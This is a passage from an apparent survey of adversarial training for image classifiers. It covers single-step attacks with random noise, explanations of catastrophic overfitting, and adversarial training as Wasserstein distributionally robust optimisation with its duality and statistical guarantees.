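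| Method | Noise in each coordinate | Step α | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | none | ε | not needed |
| R+FGSM | −ε/2 or +ε/2 | ε/2 | not needed |
| RS-FGSM | uniform between −ε and ε | 1.25ε | yes |
| N-FGSM | uniform between −2ε and 2ε | ε | no |

R+FGSM is the oldest of the noisy variants. Tramèr and colleagues proposed it in 2017 because the loss can have small peaks very close to the original image, where the gradient points in a useless direction, and a random step moves away from them. Wong and colleagues proposed RS-FGSM, and de Jorge and colleagues proposed N-FGSM.

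If the radius is 8 on the 0-to-255 colour scale and the gradient for a colour value stays positive, FGSM shifts that value by +8. R+FGSM starts at −4 or +4 and ends at 0 or +8. RS-FGSM takes a step of 10, so a start of −5 ends at +5, while a start of +3 reaches +13 and clipping cuts it back to +8. N-FGSM can end anywhere between −8 and +24, so it trains the network on many images outside the ball. De Jorge and colleagues accept this because they treat the noise as a change to the training image and the gradient step as an attack on the changed image. Clipping around the original image would undo much of the gradient step whenever the noise was large.

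### Random starts and restarts in PGD

PGD uses a random start for a related reason. The starting point affects which local maximum it finds. When researchers test a network, they usually run PGD on each image from several random points and count the attack as successful if any run makes the network misclassify the image. These extra runs are called restarts. Restarts would multiply the computation needed for training, so researchers usually train with one random start per image and draw a new one on each pass through the data.

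One start is enough if different starts lead to similar losses, as they did in the 100,000-start experiment of Mądry and colleagues. Similarly, in the ImageNet experiments of Wong and colleagues, testing with ten restarts instead of one lowered the robust accuracy of the four main networks by only 0.03 to 0.14 percentage points. The drop reached 1.1 points for networks trained on a shortened schedule, so restarts are still worth running in a test.

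### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training fails more easily when the attack takes only a single step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a network with plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Wong and colleagues had named this failure catastrophic overfitting, because the network overfits to the attack used in training. It happens much more suddenly than robust overfitting.

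Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the average loss under FGSM, so one step solved the inner problem almost as well as many steps did. FGSM is exact when the gradient is the same everywhere in the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion checked how far this holds by measuring gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the ball. It is 1 for a linear loss and near 0 when the two gradients are unrelated. The alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch.

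*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) examined what happens to the decision boundary and found that, after the collapse, a fifth of an FGSM perturbation fooled the network more often than the whole perturbation. The full step passes through a region where the network is wrong and ends in one where it is right again. Training then uses only images that the network already classifies correctly, so nothing reverses the collapse.

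Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the failure even in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector, which amplifies small noise, and its weights had grown much larger than those of the others. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find comparable filters in deep networks.

The effect of a random start depends heavily on the perturbation radius. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, plain FGSM worked up to 6/255 and RS-FGSM up to 9/255. On ImageNet, results at 6/255 conflict. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw RS-FGSM collapse after three epochs while plain FGSM survived, whereas de Jorge and colleagues saw plain FGSM collapse to 0.08% robust accuracy while RS-FGSM kept 16.49%. Chance may explain part of the disagreement, because ImageNet runs take a lot of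 compute and Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat theirs with different random seeds.

### Does noise help by adding variety?

Wong and colleagues got the idea of random starts from the free method, which carries over the perturbation from the previous batch. They suspected that this perturbation helps only because it is nonzero. They tested this on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, using a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

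| Starting point | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8/255 | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16/255 | 0.00% |

They concluded that FGSM with a random start is as effective as PGD training. This holds against the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but seven-step PGD reached 50.69% with the same faster training schedule, taking 69 minutes compared with 12 for the single-step method. An exact verifier confirmed that the robustness from single-step training was real on small MNIST networks, proving 96.8% of test images safe at radius 0.1, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

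They argued that the training perturbations have to cover the whole ball. Plain FGSM moves every coordinate up or down by exactly ε, and R+FGSM moves it by ε or not at all, so the network may learn to resist only those values. The last row of the table supports this. With a step of 2ε, clipping leaves every coordinate at the edge of its range, whatever the noise, and training fails. PGD attacks also tended to produce smaller changes on collapsed networks than on healthy ones. On MNIST at radius 0.3, R+FGSM averaged 34.6% over ten runs with a standard deviation of 36 points, while uniform noise with a full step gave 86.2% and varied by less than one point.

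Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the explanation by removing the variety from PGD. They ran the usual ten-step attack, then moved each coordinate of the final perturbation to −ε or +ε, so the network never trained on a point inside the ball. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. A network can therefore become robust without training on interior points if the attack chooses the right corner of the ball.

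This is not conclusive for single-step training, where the attack is less accurate, but other experiments cover that case. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli started from random corners of the ball and took a step of 1.5ε, which limits each coordinate to four possible values. They got 42.72%, compared with 42.69% for RS-FGSM. The noise also does not have to change between epochs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training*, gave each image one fixed noise pattern for the whole of training. Collapse did not occur, and robust accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 45.4% when they drew fresh noise each time.

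In another experiment, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli computed the gradient at one noisy image, added the gradient step to a different one, and varied the distance between the two. Training collapsed earlier when the two images were further apart, even though the perturbations were about as diverse as before. Noise therefore seems to help only when the gradient is computed at the point where the step begins.

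### Does noise help by shortening the perturbation?

Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed a simpler explanation. Clipping makes an RS-FGSM perturbation shorter than a plain FGSM one, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Their lemma bounds the expected length for a step size α between 0 and 2ε:

E‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 ).

The right-hand side grows from √d·ε/√3 for pure noise to √d·ε, the length of a plain FGSM perturbation, at α = 2ε. The earlier example, with radius 8, step 10 and a positive gradient, shows where the formula comes from. Five eighths of the starts are above −2 and end at +8 after clipping. The rest end evenly spread between 2 and 8, where the average square is 28. The overall average square is 5/8 × 64 + 3/8 × 28 = 50.5, and its square root is about 7.1. With these settings, an RS-FGSM perturbation is about as long as a plain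 FGSM perturbation with a step of 7/255.

If only the perturbation's length matters, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do as well as RS-FGSM. It reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for RS-FGSM and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step. They concluded that the randomness is not important in itself.

But they stopped these runs early, before a collapse could affect the result, and the conclusion looks weaker over longer training. In the 200-epoch runs of Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, plain FGSM collapsed with steps of 6/255, 7/255 and 8/255. It didn't collapse at 5/255, but its robust accuracy was only 36.4%. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that the random start in RS-FGSM only delayed the collapse, from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70. They avoided it for all 110 epochs by starting from perturbations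 saved earlier in training, which already point in a damaging direction.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also separated the effect of a perturbation's length from that of its direction. They computed RS-FGSM perturbations and stretched them to the length of plain FGSM ones. At radius 8/255, training avoided catastrophic overfitting if the original step was at most 0.75ε. Perturbations made with these smaller steps point more towards the noise and less along the gradient signs, so direction matters as well as length. But following the noise too closely lowered robust accuracy. With stretched perturbations, the best robust accuracy was 34.1% for a step of 0.25ε and 43.8% for 0.75ε.

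Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not rely on shorter steps for their own remedy. GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss,

1 − cos( gradient at x, gradient at x + η ),

with η drawn uniformly from the ball. This trains the network to keep its gradient steady across the ball, so that a single full step stays accurate. The noise has no part in the attack and only picks the place where the penalty compares gradients. GradAlign prevented collapse at radii up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient.

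### Stronger noise and longer perturbations

N-FGSM is the main evidence against the length explanation. For noise between −k and k, de Jorge and colleagues show that the expected squared length is

E‖δ‖₂² = d( k²/3 + α² ).

With N-FGSM's settings, k = 2ε and α = ε, the mean squared length of the perturbation is 7/3 · dε², compared with dε² for plain FGSM and about 0.79dε² for RS-FGSM. At radius 8/255, the typical change to a coordinate is 12.2/255 for N-FGSM, 8/255 for FGSM and 7.1/255 for RS-FGSM. If long perturbations caused the collapse, N-FGSM should have been the worst of the three. The figures below are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

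| Radius | FGSM | RS-FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM | PGD training, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 56.33% | 54.87% | 56.27% | 56.62% | 58.85% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 46.08% | 48.14% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0% | 0% | 40.75% | 41.56% | 45.02% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 26.64% | 27.67% | 32.22% |

N-FGSM matches or slightly beats GradAlign with a third of the compute. This also holds under AutoAttack, where N-FGSM reaches 44.36% accuracy and GradAlign 44.11% at a radius of 8/255. Ten-step PGD training is still better than both, and its lead grows with the radius.

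Shortening cannot explain N-FGSM's success, whether distance is measured from the original image, as in the lemma, or from the noisy image. The distance from the noisy image matters for the linear approximation because these methods compute the gradient there. By the same arithmetic as before, RS-FGSM's step from that point is about 7.6/255 per coordinate after clipping, still shorter than plain FGSM's 8/255. But N-FGSM's step is exactly 8/255, the same as plain FGSM's, and N-FGSM does not collapse.

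Lengthening the perturbation does not prevent collapse either. When De Jorge and colleagues raised the step size without adding noise, training collapsed at every value they tried. Larger steps need more noise. With k = ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy and a step of 1.5ε gave zero, while with k = 0.5ε even 1.25ε failed. The shape of the noise does not seem to matter, since Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli had already found that removing the clipping from RS-FGSM raised robust accuracy from 43.57% to 47.56% and extended the range over which training did not collapse from 8/255 to 11/255.

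De Jorge and colleagues think that strong noise smooths the loss. Their plots of the loss around a test image are close to flat planes for N-FGSM and GradAlign, and jagged for the methods that collapsed. This fits older theory on noise as a penalty on sharp changes in the network's output. But the plots come from the end of training, so they show only that the networks that avoided collapse had a smoother loss. A network that avoided collapse for some other reason might look smooth too. N-FGSM also needs some tuning, because its default noise was too weak at the largest radii on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and with a larger network on CIFAR-10.

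### Explanations that do not depend on noise

Noise is not necessary to prevent collapse, since several remedies work without it. Li and colleagues prevented collapse by replacing ReLUs with smoother functions or by making the first convolutional layer skip every other position. A small vision transformer trained with plain FGSM did not collapse even at 16/255.

In *ZeroGrad*, Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021) attribute collapse to the tiny entries of the gradient. A slight change in the weights can flip the sign of an entry close to zero, which switches the perturbation of that colour value between −ε and +ε. Setting the smallest 35% of entries to zero gave 47.55% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 45.10% for RS-FGSM. Their other method computes the gradient at three random starting points and keeps only the coordinates whose signs agree at all three, which gave 47.85%. In the comparison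 by de Jorge and colleagues, however, zeroing small entries left only 13.06% at 16/255, less than half of what N-FGSM kept, and the three-point method sometimes collapsed. Golgooni and colleagues also report that Bai Li and colleagues (2020) saw brief collapses even in successful runs and suggested that random starts help the network recover from them.

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns what changes inside the network. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports that, before the collapse, the attack already lowers the loss on a few training images when it should raise it. Penalising these abnormal examples prevented the collapse with little extra computation. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several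 classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. In this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the pattern, which would explain why accuracy under FGSM jumps to more than 80%.

Pan (2026) gives the most detailed recent account in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*. Pan retrained a network with plain FGSM and saved the weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under PGD throughout. Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within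 7.5% of its level along the whole path, but robust accuracy fell by about 70%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back towards the average.

To counter collapse, Pan resets the weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops. The method starts from random noise of ±ε/2, as R+FGSM does, and adds penalties that keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close together. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs still collapsed without the reset, but none did with it, and the runs with the reset averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack. This is strong evidence that the reset works for that method, but weaker evidence about what causes collapse in general. The theory assumes that the weights drift without a consistent direction. Pan acknowledges that this is false for plain FGSM, where the reset fails, yet the detailed measurements came from plain FGSM.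 A flat training loss also better explains why the network stays collapsed than why it left the robust region.

These accounts could all be partly right, since they describe the gradient, the features and the weights during the same event. Researchers still don't agree on the cause. Variety is the weakest of the original explanations, and a shorter step helps but cannot explain N-FGSM's results. *SORA* (June 2026) reviews the field and lists randomisation as one of several families of remedies, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* proposes a remedy without noise.

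### Noise in the search and noise in the objective

The random start in PGD or RS-FGSM matters in practice because the attack's search for the highest loss in the ball is imperfect, and because a network trained with a poor search can learn to make that search fail. An attack that solved the inner problem exactly would find the highest loss from any starting point, so the random start would not change the adversarial risk.

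The noise in N-FGSM would still matter, because the attack is centred on the noisy image. With an exact attack in place of the single step, N-FGSM would minimise

E over z and η of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(z + η + δ; θ) ],

which is the adversarial risk on a noisier copy of the data. The noise does change the objective here, but its distribution is fixed in advance and the adversary has no say in it. None of the explanations for the random start derives the noise from a worst case over distributions. For that, the adversary would have to choose the distribution of the perturbed images itself, from a stated set or at a stated price.

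## Distributionally robust optimisation and why adversarial training is a case of it

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the adversary chooses a whole distribution of examples. Write P for the distribution of the data. In training, P gives each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n. A DRO problem has the form

min over θ of [ max over Q in U of E_Q[ ℓ(z; θ) ] ],

where E_Q is the average when examples come from the distribution Q. The ambiguity set U contains every distribution that the adversary may choose. If P is its only member, the problem reduces to ordinary training. Usually U is a ball, the set of all distributions within some distance of P, and the choice of distance decides what the adversary can do.

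### Reweighting examples or moving them

The φ-divergences, one common family of distances, compare the weights that two distributions give to the same example:

D(Q ‖ P) = E_P[ φ( Q(z)/P(z) ) ],

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The choice φ(t) = t ln t gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES applies to class probabilities. If Q puts any weight on an example that P leaves out, this divergence is infinite. The adversary can therefore make some training examples count for more and others for less, but cannot alter any of them.

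Suppose two images have losses of 0.1 and 2.3. The average loss is 1.2 with equal weights and 1.86 with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which have a divergence of about 0.19 from equal weights. The average cannot exceed 2.3, however large the divergence ball, because neither image has a higher loss. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that the worst case over such a ball depends only on how the losses are distributed, so it makes no difference where the images lie or what else lies near them.

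In *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, Birrell and Shen (2026) rule out φ-divergence balls as a model of adversarial attacks for this reason. A few φ-divergences, such as total variation, can remain finite when new examples are added, but their value is the same whether the new example is a barely altered photograph or random static.

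A Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the data have to move. Its definition uses couplings. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (z, z′) in which z follows P and z′ follows Q. One can read it as a plan for turning P into Q, with each pair saying where some of the weight starts and ends. For a distance d between examples, the Wasserstein distance of order p is

W_p(P, Q) = min over couplings of ( E[ d(z, z′)ᵖ ] )^(1/p),

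and at order infinity it is the longest single move, again under the best coupling.

For example, let P put half its weight at 0 and half at 1, and let Q put half at 0.1 and half at 1.2. The best plan moves the two halves by 0.1 and 0.2. The distance is 0.15 at order 1, about 0.158 at order 2 and 0.2 at order infinity. Sending each half to the other's destination would also turn P into Q, but the average move would be 1.05.

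The adversary in adversarial training may change the input but not the label, so the distance has to forbid label changes. The standard choice is

d(z, z′) = ‖x − x′‖ if y = y′, and infinity otherwise.

Under this distance, any Q at a finite distance from P has exactly the same share of each class.

### The order-infinity identity

The adversarial risk of a network equals its worst expected loss over a Wasserstein ball of order infinity with the same radius:

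max over W∞(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(z; θ) ] = E_P[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(z + δ; θ) ].

*Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) gave a short proof that adversarial training is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) worked out the exact conditions. The argument has two halves. For fixed weights θ, let m(z) be the highest loss within ε of the example z.

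No distribution in the ball does better than the right-hand side:

1. Take any Q in the ball. Some coupling of P and Q then moves no example by more than ε, except perhaps on a set of probability zero.
2. In each pair (z, z′), the example z′ has the same label as z and lies within ε of it, so ℓ(z′; θ) ≤ m(z).
3. Average both sides over the coupling. The left side becomes E_Q[ ℓ(z; θ) ], because z′ follows Q, and the right side becomes E_P[ m(z) ].

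Some distribution in the ball reaches this bound:

4. For each z, let δ*(z) be a perturbation of size at most ε at which the loss equals m(z).
5. Move every z to z + δ*(z), and let Q* be the resulting distribution. No example has moved by more than ε, so Q* is in the ball.
6. The expected loss under Q* is E_P[ m(z) ].

The two sides are equal for every θ, so the same weights minimise both. Adversarial training is therefore DRO with this ambiguity set, to the extent that the attack solves the inner problem.

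Step 3 also implies that the adversary in the order-infinity problem gains nothing by choosing perturbations at random. A coupling may split the weight of one image among many destinations, which amounts to a random attack, but the average loss over those destinations cannot exceed the loss at the worst of them. Pydi and Jog prove that, under mild conditions on the loss, random and deterministic attacks give the same adversarial risk.

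Step 4 requires δ*(z) to be a measurable function of z, so that Q* is a distribution. Roughly, this means that one can assign probabilities to where the moved examples land. With finitely many training images and a continuous loss, the condition holds automatically, and one can pick any maximiser for each image. With a continuous population, one has to prove that the infinitely many maximisers can be chosen so that δ* is measurable. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) uses a classical measurable selection theorem for this kind of step.

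Pydi and Jog found that even the adversarial risk can be undefined, because the set of inputs within ε of a Borel measurable decision region is not always Borel measurable. In those cases the risk is defined only after one enlarges the class of measurable sets. They show that the identity holds for inputs in Euclidean space whenever the loss is Lebesgue measurable in the input, a condition that every practical network satisfies. If the loss is also upper semi-continuous, as every continuous loss is, a measurable map attains the worst case.

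*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) allows transport costs that need not be distances, but its result is slightly weaker. The worst case at radius ε lies between the adversarial risk at ε and the adversarial risk at any larger radius. It can exceed the adversarial risk at ε if the loss jumps just outside the ball.

### What the order changes

At a finite order, the radius limits an average of the moves, so the adversary can move one example less and another further. For example, suppose the radius is 1 and two data points have different labels, so each has its own loss function. The loss rises by 1 per unit moved at the first point and by 3 at the second. If the points move by a and b, the average loss rises by (a + 3b)/2.

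| Order | Limit on the moves | a | b | Rise in average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| infinity | a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | (a⁴ + b⁴)/2 ≤ 1 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 2.08 |
| 2 | (a² + b²)/2 ≤ 1 | 0.45 | 1.34 | 2.24 |
| 1 | (a + b)/2 ≤ 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

At order infinity each point can move up to the radius, and moving the flatter point less would not let the steeper one move further. At order 2 each point moves in proportion to its slope. At order 1 only the steeper point moves, by twice the radius.

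For linear losses, the rise at order p is ε times (average of slope^q)^(1/q), where q = p/(p − 1). This factor is the mean slope at order infinity, the root mean square slope at order 2 and the largest slope at order 1. For smooth losses and a very small radius, Chu gives the same expression as an approximation, with the norm of the input gradient in place of the slope.

A distribution within ε of P at a higher order is also within ε at every lower one, so the worst-case loss never rises with the order. Adversarial risk is therefore the smallest worst-case loss in the family. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) describes the usual Wasserstein robustness as a stronger notion than adversarial robustness. In experiments on MNIST, Staib and Jegelka saw the problem approach the adversarial case as they raised the order from 2 to 7. The distances their adversary moved individual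 images clustered more and more tightly around the common radius of 0.1.

A stronger adversary is not always a more realistic one, though. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an adversary at order 2 could turn about four images from black to white and leave the rest alone, since an all-black image is about 55 from an all-white one. No human would accept the old labels for those four. With unbounded inputs, the worst-case loss can even be infinite, as Chu shows for squared error in linear regression at order 1. Moving a tiny share of the data a distance D uses budget in proportion to D but raises the loss in proportion to D².

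### Strong duality

Finite orders look much harder to work with, because the shared budget ties all the examples together. Strong duality removes most of this difficulty. For any finite order p,

max over W_p(P, Q) ≤ ε of E_Q[ ℓ(z; θ) ] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λεᵖ + E_P[ max over z′ of ( ℓ(z′; θ) − λ d(z, z′)ᵖ ) ] }.

The number λ sets the penalty for moving data. Inside the average, the adversary moves each example to wherever the loss minus this penalty is highest, with no limit on the distance. The term λεᵖ is the penalty for moving the data by the full amount allowed. Lowering λ makes the second term larger because the adversary moves examples further, while raising it keeps examples closer to where they started but makes the first term larger. The minimum is at the λ for which the adversary moves the data by exactly the amount allowed, or at λ = 0 if the adversary doesn't need the full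 amount.

In the two-point example at order 2, moving a point with slope g by t gains gt − λt². The best move is g/(2λ), which gains g²/(4λ). Averaging this gain over slopes of 1 and 3 gives 1.25/λ, so the right-hand side is the minimum of λ + 1.25/λ. The minimum is 2.24, at λ ≈ 1.12, where the best moves are 0.45 and 1.34, as in the table.

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove the result by treating the worst-case loss as a function L(ρ) of the transport budget ρ = εᵖ. This function is concave because an equal mixture of two distributions has their average loss and uses at most the average of their budgets. It is therefore the lower envelope of its tangent lines. The tangent with slope λ has height λρ + max over r of ( L(r) − λr ), where the second term is the most the adversary can achieve with no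 budget limit but a penalty of λ per unit of transport. Taking the lowest tangent at ρ = εᵖ gives the formula.

The proof also needs a measurability condition, which makes it possible to maximise separately for each example and then average. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds for all positive budgets if and only if this condition holds.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with i.i.d. Structure* (2025) explains that duality reduces a search over an infinite-dimensional set of distributions to a search over one number, λ. The inner maximum is still as hard to compute as before, but once λ is fixed, an algorithm can attack each image separately. Training methods for the Wasserstein distance of order 2 rely on this.

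Duality also covers adversarial training itself if the transport cost is zero for moves up to a distance ε and infinite for longer ones. Birrell and Shen show that the formula then gives the adversarial risk. Multiplying these costs by a positive λ doesn't change them, so the best choice is to let λ go to zero, which leaves the average over data points of the highest loss within ε of each.

### What DRO promises about new data

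Much of the interest in DRO comes from statistics, where the adversary represents sampling error, the difference between the training sample and the true distribution of images. Suppose the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with 95% probability over the draw of the sample. Then, with 95% probability, the robust training loss, which is the worst expected loss over the set, is an upper bound on the average loss on new data, whatever weights training produces.

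*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* builds finite-sample guarantees on this argument. Wasserstein balls suit it because a ball around a finite sample can contain continuous distributions, while a Kullback–Leibler ball of any radius contains none. Staib and Jegelka extend the argument to adversarial attacks. If the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the sample, then by the triangle inequality, training with radius ε₁ + ε₂ bounds the adversarial risk on new data at radius ε₂.

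The problem is that an ε₁ large enough for the ball to contain the true distribution would also let the adversary change images beyond recognition. The distance between a sample of n points and the distribution it came from typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d) in dimension d. For 50,000 images in 3,072 dimensions, this factor is 0.996, so the distance has barely shrunk. Halving it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. Real photographs vary in far fewer directions than they have colour values, but even in 30 dimensions, halving the distance would take about a billion times as many images.

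The argument fails outright for the ball behind adversarial training. If changing a label counts as an infinite distance and the sample has slightly the wrong share of cats, the true distribution is infinitely far away. With a finite label distance, the argument would still fail at order infinity. When the data fall into separate clusters and the sample's shares are slightly off, some weight has to cross the gap between clusters, and the order-infinity distance is the length of the longest move, however little weight makes it.

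### The 2026 results

Later work drops the requirement that the ball contain the true distribution. It fixes the radius at the size of the expected attacks and compares the robust loss on the sample with the robust loss on the population.

Birrell and Shen proved such a result in March 2026. They assume that the loss always lies between 0 and some number β, and that it changes at a limited rate as the input moves. For the best weights in each case, the lowest robust loss on n samples then differs from its population value by more than 2Dₙ + s, in either given direction, with probability at most

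exp( −2ns²/β² ).

With 50,000 images, β = 1 and s = 0.01, this is about 1 in 22,000. A companion theorem shows that weights that are nearly optimal on the sample are also nearly optimal for the population. The results cover the hard limit of adversarial training as well as softer limits, and the bounds do not depend on the radius. Some earlier bounds got worse as the radius shrank, and others did not go to zero with more data.

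The weak point is Dₙ, which measures how many essentially different loss functions the network can produce. For a fixed network, it shrinks roughly like 1/√n, without the curse of dimension, but in standard estimates it also grows like the square root of the number of weights. For a network with hundreds of millions of weights and 50,000 images, such an estimate puts Dₙ far above β. The guarantee is then vacuous, since no two losses can differ by more than β. Robust overfitting suggests that the gap between the sample and the population is real, not just an artefact of the proof. The theorem also applies to the exact inner maximum, whereas PGD only finds a lower bound on it.

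*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, September 2026) proves central limit theorems for a simplified version of the problem. A central limit theorem gives the typical size of the random error and the shape of its distribution, so in principle it leads to a confidence interval rather than just a bound. In the simplified version, the classifier can be any measurable function, the loss is one minus the probability of the correct label, and a transport cost penalises the adversary's perturbations. The optimal robust risk on a sample of size n then differs from its own average by an approximately normal error of order 1/√n.

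That average may still differ from the population value. To close the gap, Kim and Kwon add random noise to the inputs in both the sample and the population, and prove a second theorem centred on the population risk of the noisy data. The noise serves to make the problem regular enough for the proof. Both theorems require a dual problem to have a unique solution, and Kim and Kwon prove that it does under general conditions for two classes.

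Neither theorem covers the usual attack with a hard limit. Kim and Kwon give an example in which the risk jumps after an arbitrarily small change in the data. Three equally likely classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each point within an ℓ1 ball of radius 1. The adversary moves every point to the origin, the only point all three balls share, so no classifier can do better than guess, and the risk is 2/3. If the third point starts even slightly further out, the adversary can still bring the first two together but can't bring the third to meet either of them, and the risk falls to 1/3. A limit theorem for the sample risk would need the risk to vary smoothly with the data, so Kim and Kwon assume costs such as (d/ε)ᵖ with p above 1, which approach the hard limit as p grows.

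Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the classifier learned from the sample can be than the best one. Because they allow every classifier, the bound shrinks like n^(−1/d) in three or more dimensions, which is the slow rate again. Birrell and Shen avoid this rate by restricting the network, but their bound includes a complexity term. Neither bound is yet small enough to be useful for a large image network.

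### Is the identity only a renaming?

The order-infinity identity is useful for questions about all classifiers at once, and for changing the problem. It changes nothing for a fixed network. Both sides are the same number, the worst distribution collects the worst perturbation of each example, and an engineer who learns of the identity would still run the same PGD code.

In the usual formulation, the attack responds to a given classifier. If the attack is treated as a choice of distribution, one can instead fix it in advance and find the lowest error any classifier could achieve against it. That error is a lower limit on the adversarial risk of every classifier. Pydi and Jog prove that, for two classes in Euclidean space, the highest of these limits over all attacks equals the lowest achievable adversarial risk. They also prove that the game between adversary and classifier has an equilibrium,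 in which neither side gains by changing its choice.

Earlier work had shown that this lowest risk is (1 − D)/2 for two equally common classes. Here D is the smallest possible share of pairs more than 2ε apart, over all ways of pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other. If a fifth of the inputs can be paired within 2ε, then D is 0.8 and no classifier can get below a risk of 10%. The adversary moves both members of each close pair to a point between them, where the classifier can only guess. Pydi and Jog extend the formula to classes of unequal size. The formula gives only the risk of the best possible classifier, so it doesn't show whether training a neural network will get near that risk.

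Other proofs also rely on exchanging the minimum and maximum. Networks are trained on cross-entropy because error rates have no useful gradient, but a classifier that minimises cross-entropy under attack may not also minimise errors under attack. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) and *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) study this question for two classes, using minimax theorems over order-infinity Wasserstein balls.

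Treating adversarial training as a problem about distributions also lets us change its parts. Lowering the order of the Wasserstein distance gives the adversary one budget shared across all examples, so the examples interact. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that at order 2, attacking each example separately can use more transport cost than necessary, because swapping two destinations may lower the total. We can also soften the limit, so that perturbations up to ε carry no penalty and larger ones carry an increasing penalty. Birrell and Shen report that earlier experiments found better robustness with limits of this kind.

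One can even combine the two kinds of ambiguity set. Birrell and Shen analyse an adversary who first reweights the examples, at a φ-divergence cost, and then moves them, at a transport cost. In the Kullback–Leibler version with budget r, the worst case is

min over λ > 0 of { λr + λ ln E_P[ exp( ℓ_λ(z)/λ ) ] },

where ℓ_λ(z) is the highest value of loss minus λ times the transport cost that the adversary can reach from z. The exponential gives more weight to images on which the attack does the most damage. They report that this reweighting has improved on PGD training, TRADES and MART in earlier experiments.

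When the penalty for moving data has a fixed weight, an adversary can move each example to a single worst point, if one exists. When the examples instead share a limit on total movement, Staib and Jegelka note that the worst-case distribution may have to split one example's probability between two points. In their work on regularised adversarial training, Wang and colleagues keep the order-infinity Wasserstein ball but penalise the adversary for departing from uniform noise, which spreads the worst-case distribution over the ball around each image.

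## Training against Wasserstein shifts of the whole data set

An adversary under a Wasserstein limit of order 2 has one budget for all the images. The two practical problems in training against it are how to divide the budget among the images and how to solve an inner problem that no longer has a hard boundary.

### WRM: a price in place of a ball

Sinha, Namkoong, Volpi and Duchi proposed a method in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that people often call WRM, for Wasserstein risk minimisation. It fixes the price of moving an image and leaves the budget open:

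min over θ of E[ max over δ of ( ℓ(z + δ; θ) − (λ/2)‖δ‖₂² ) ].

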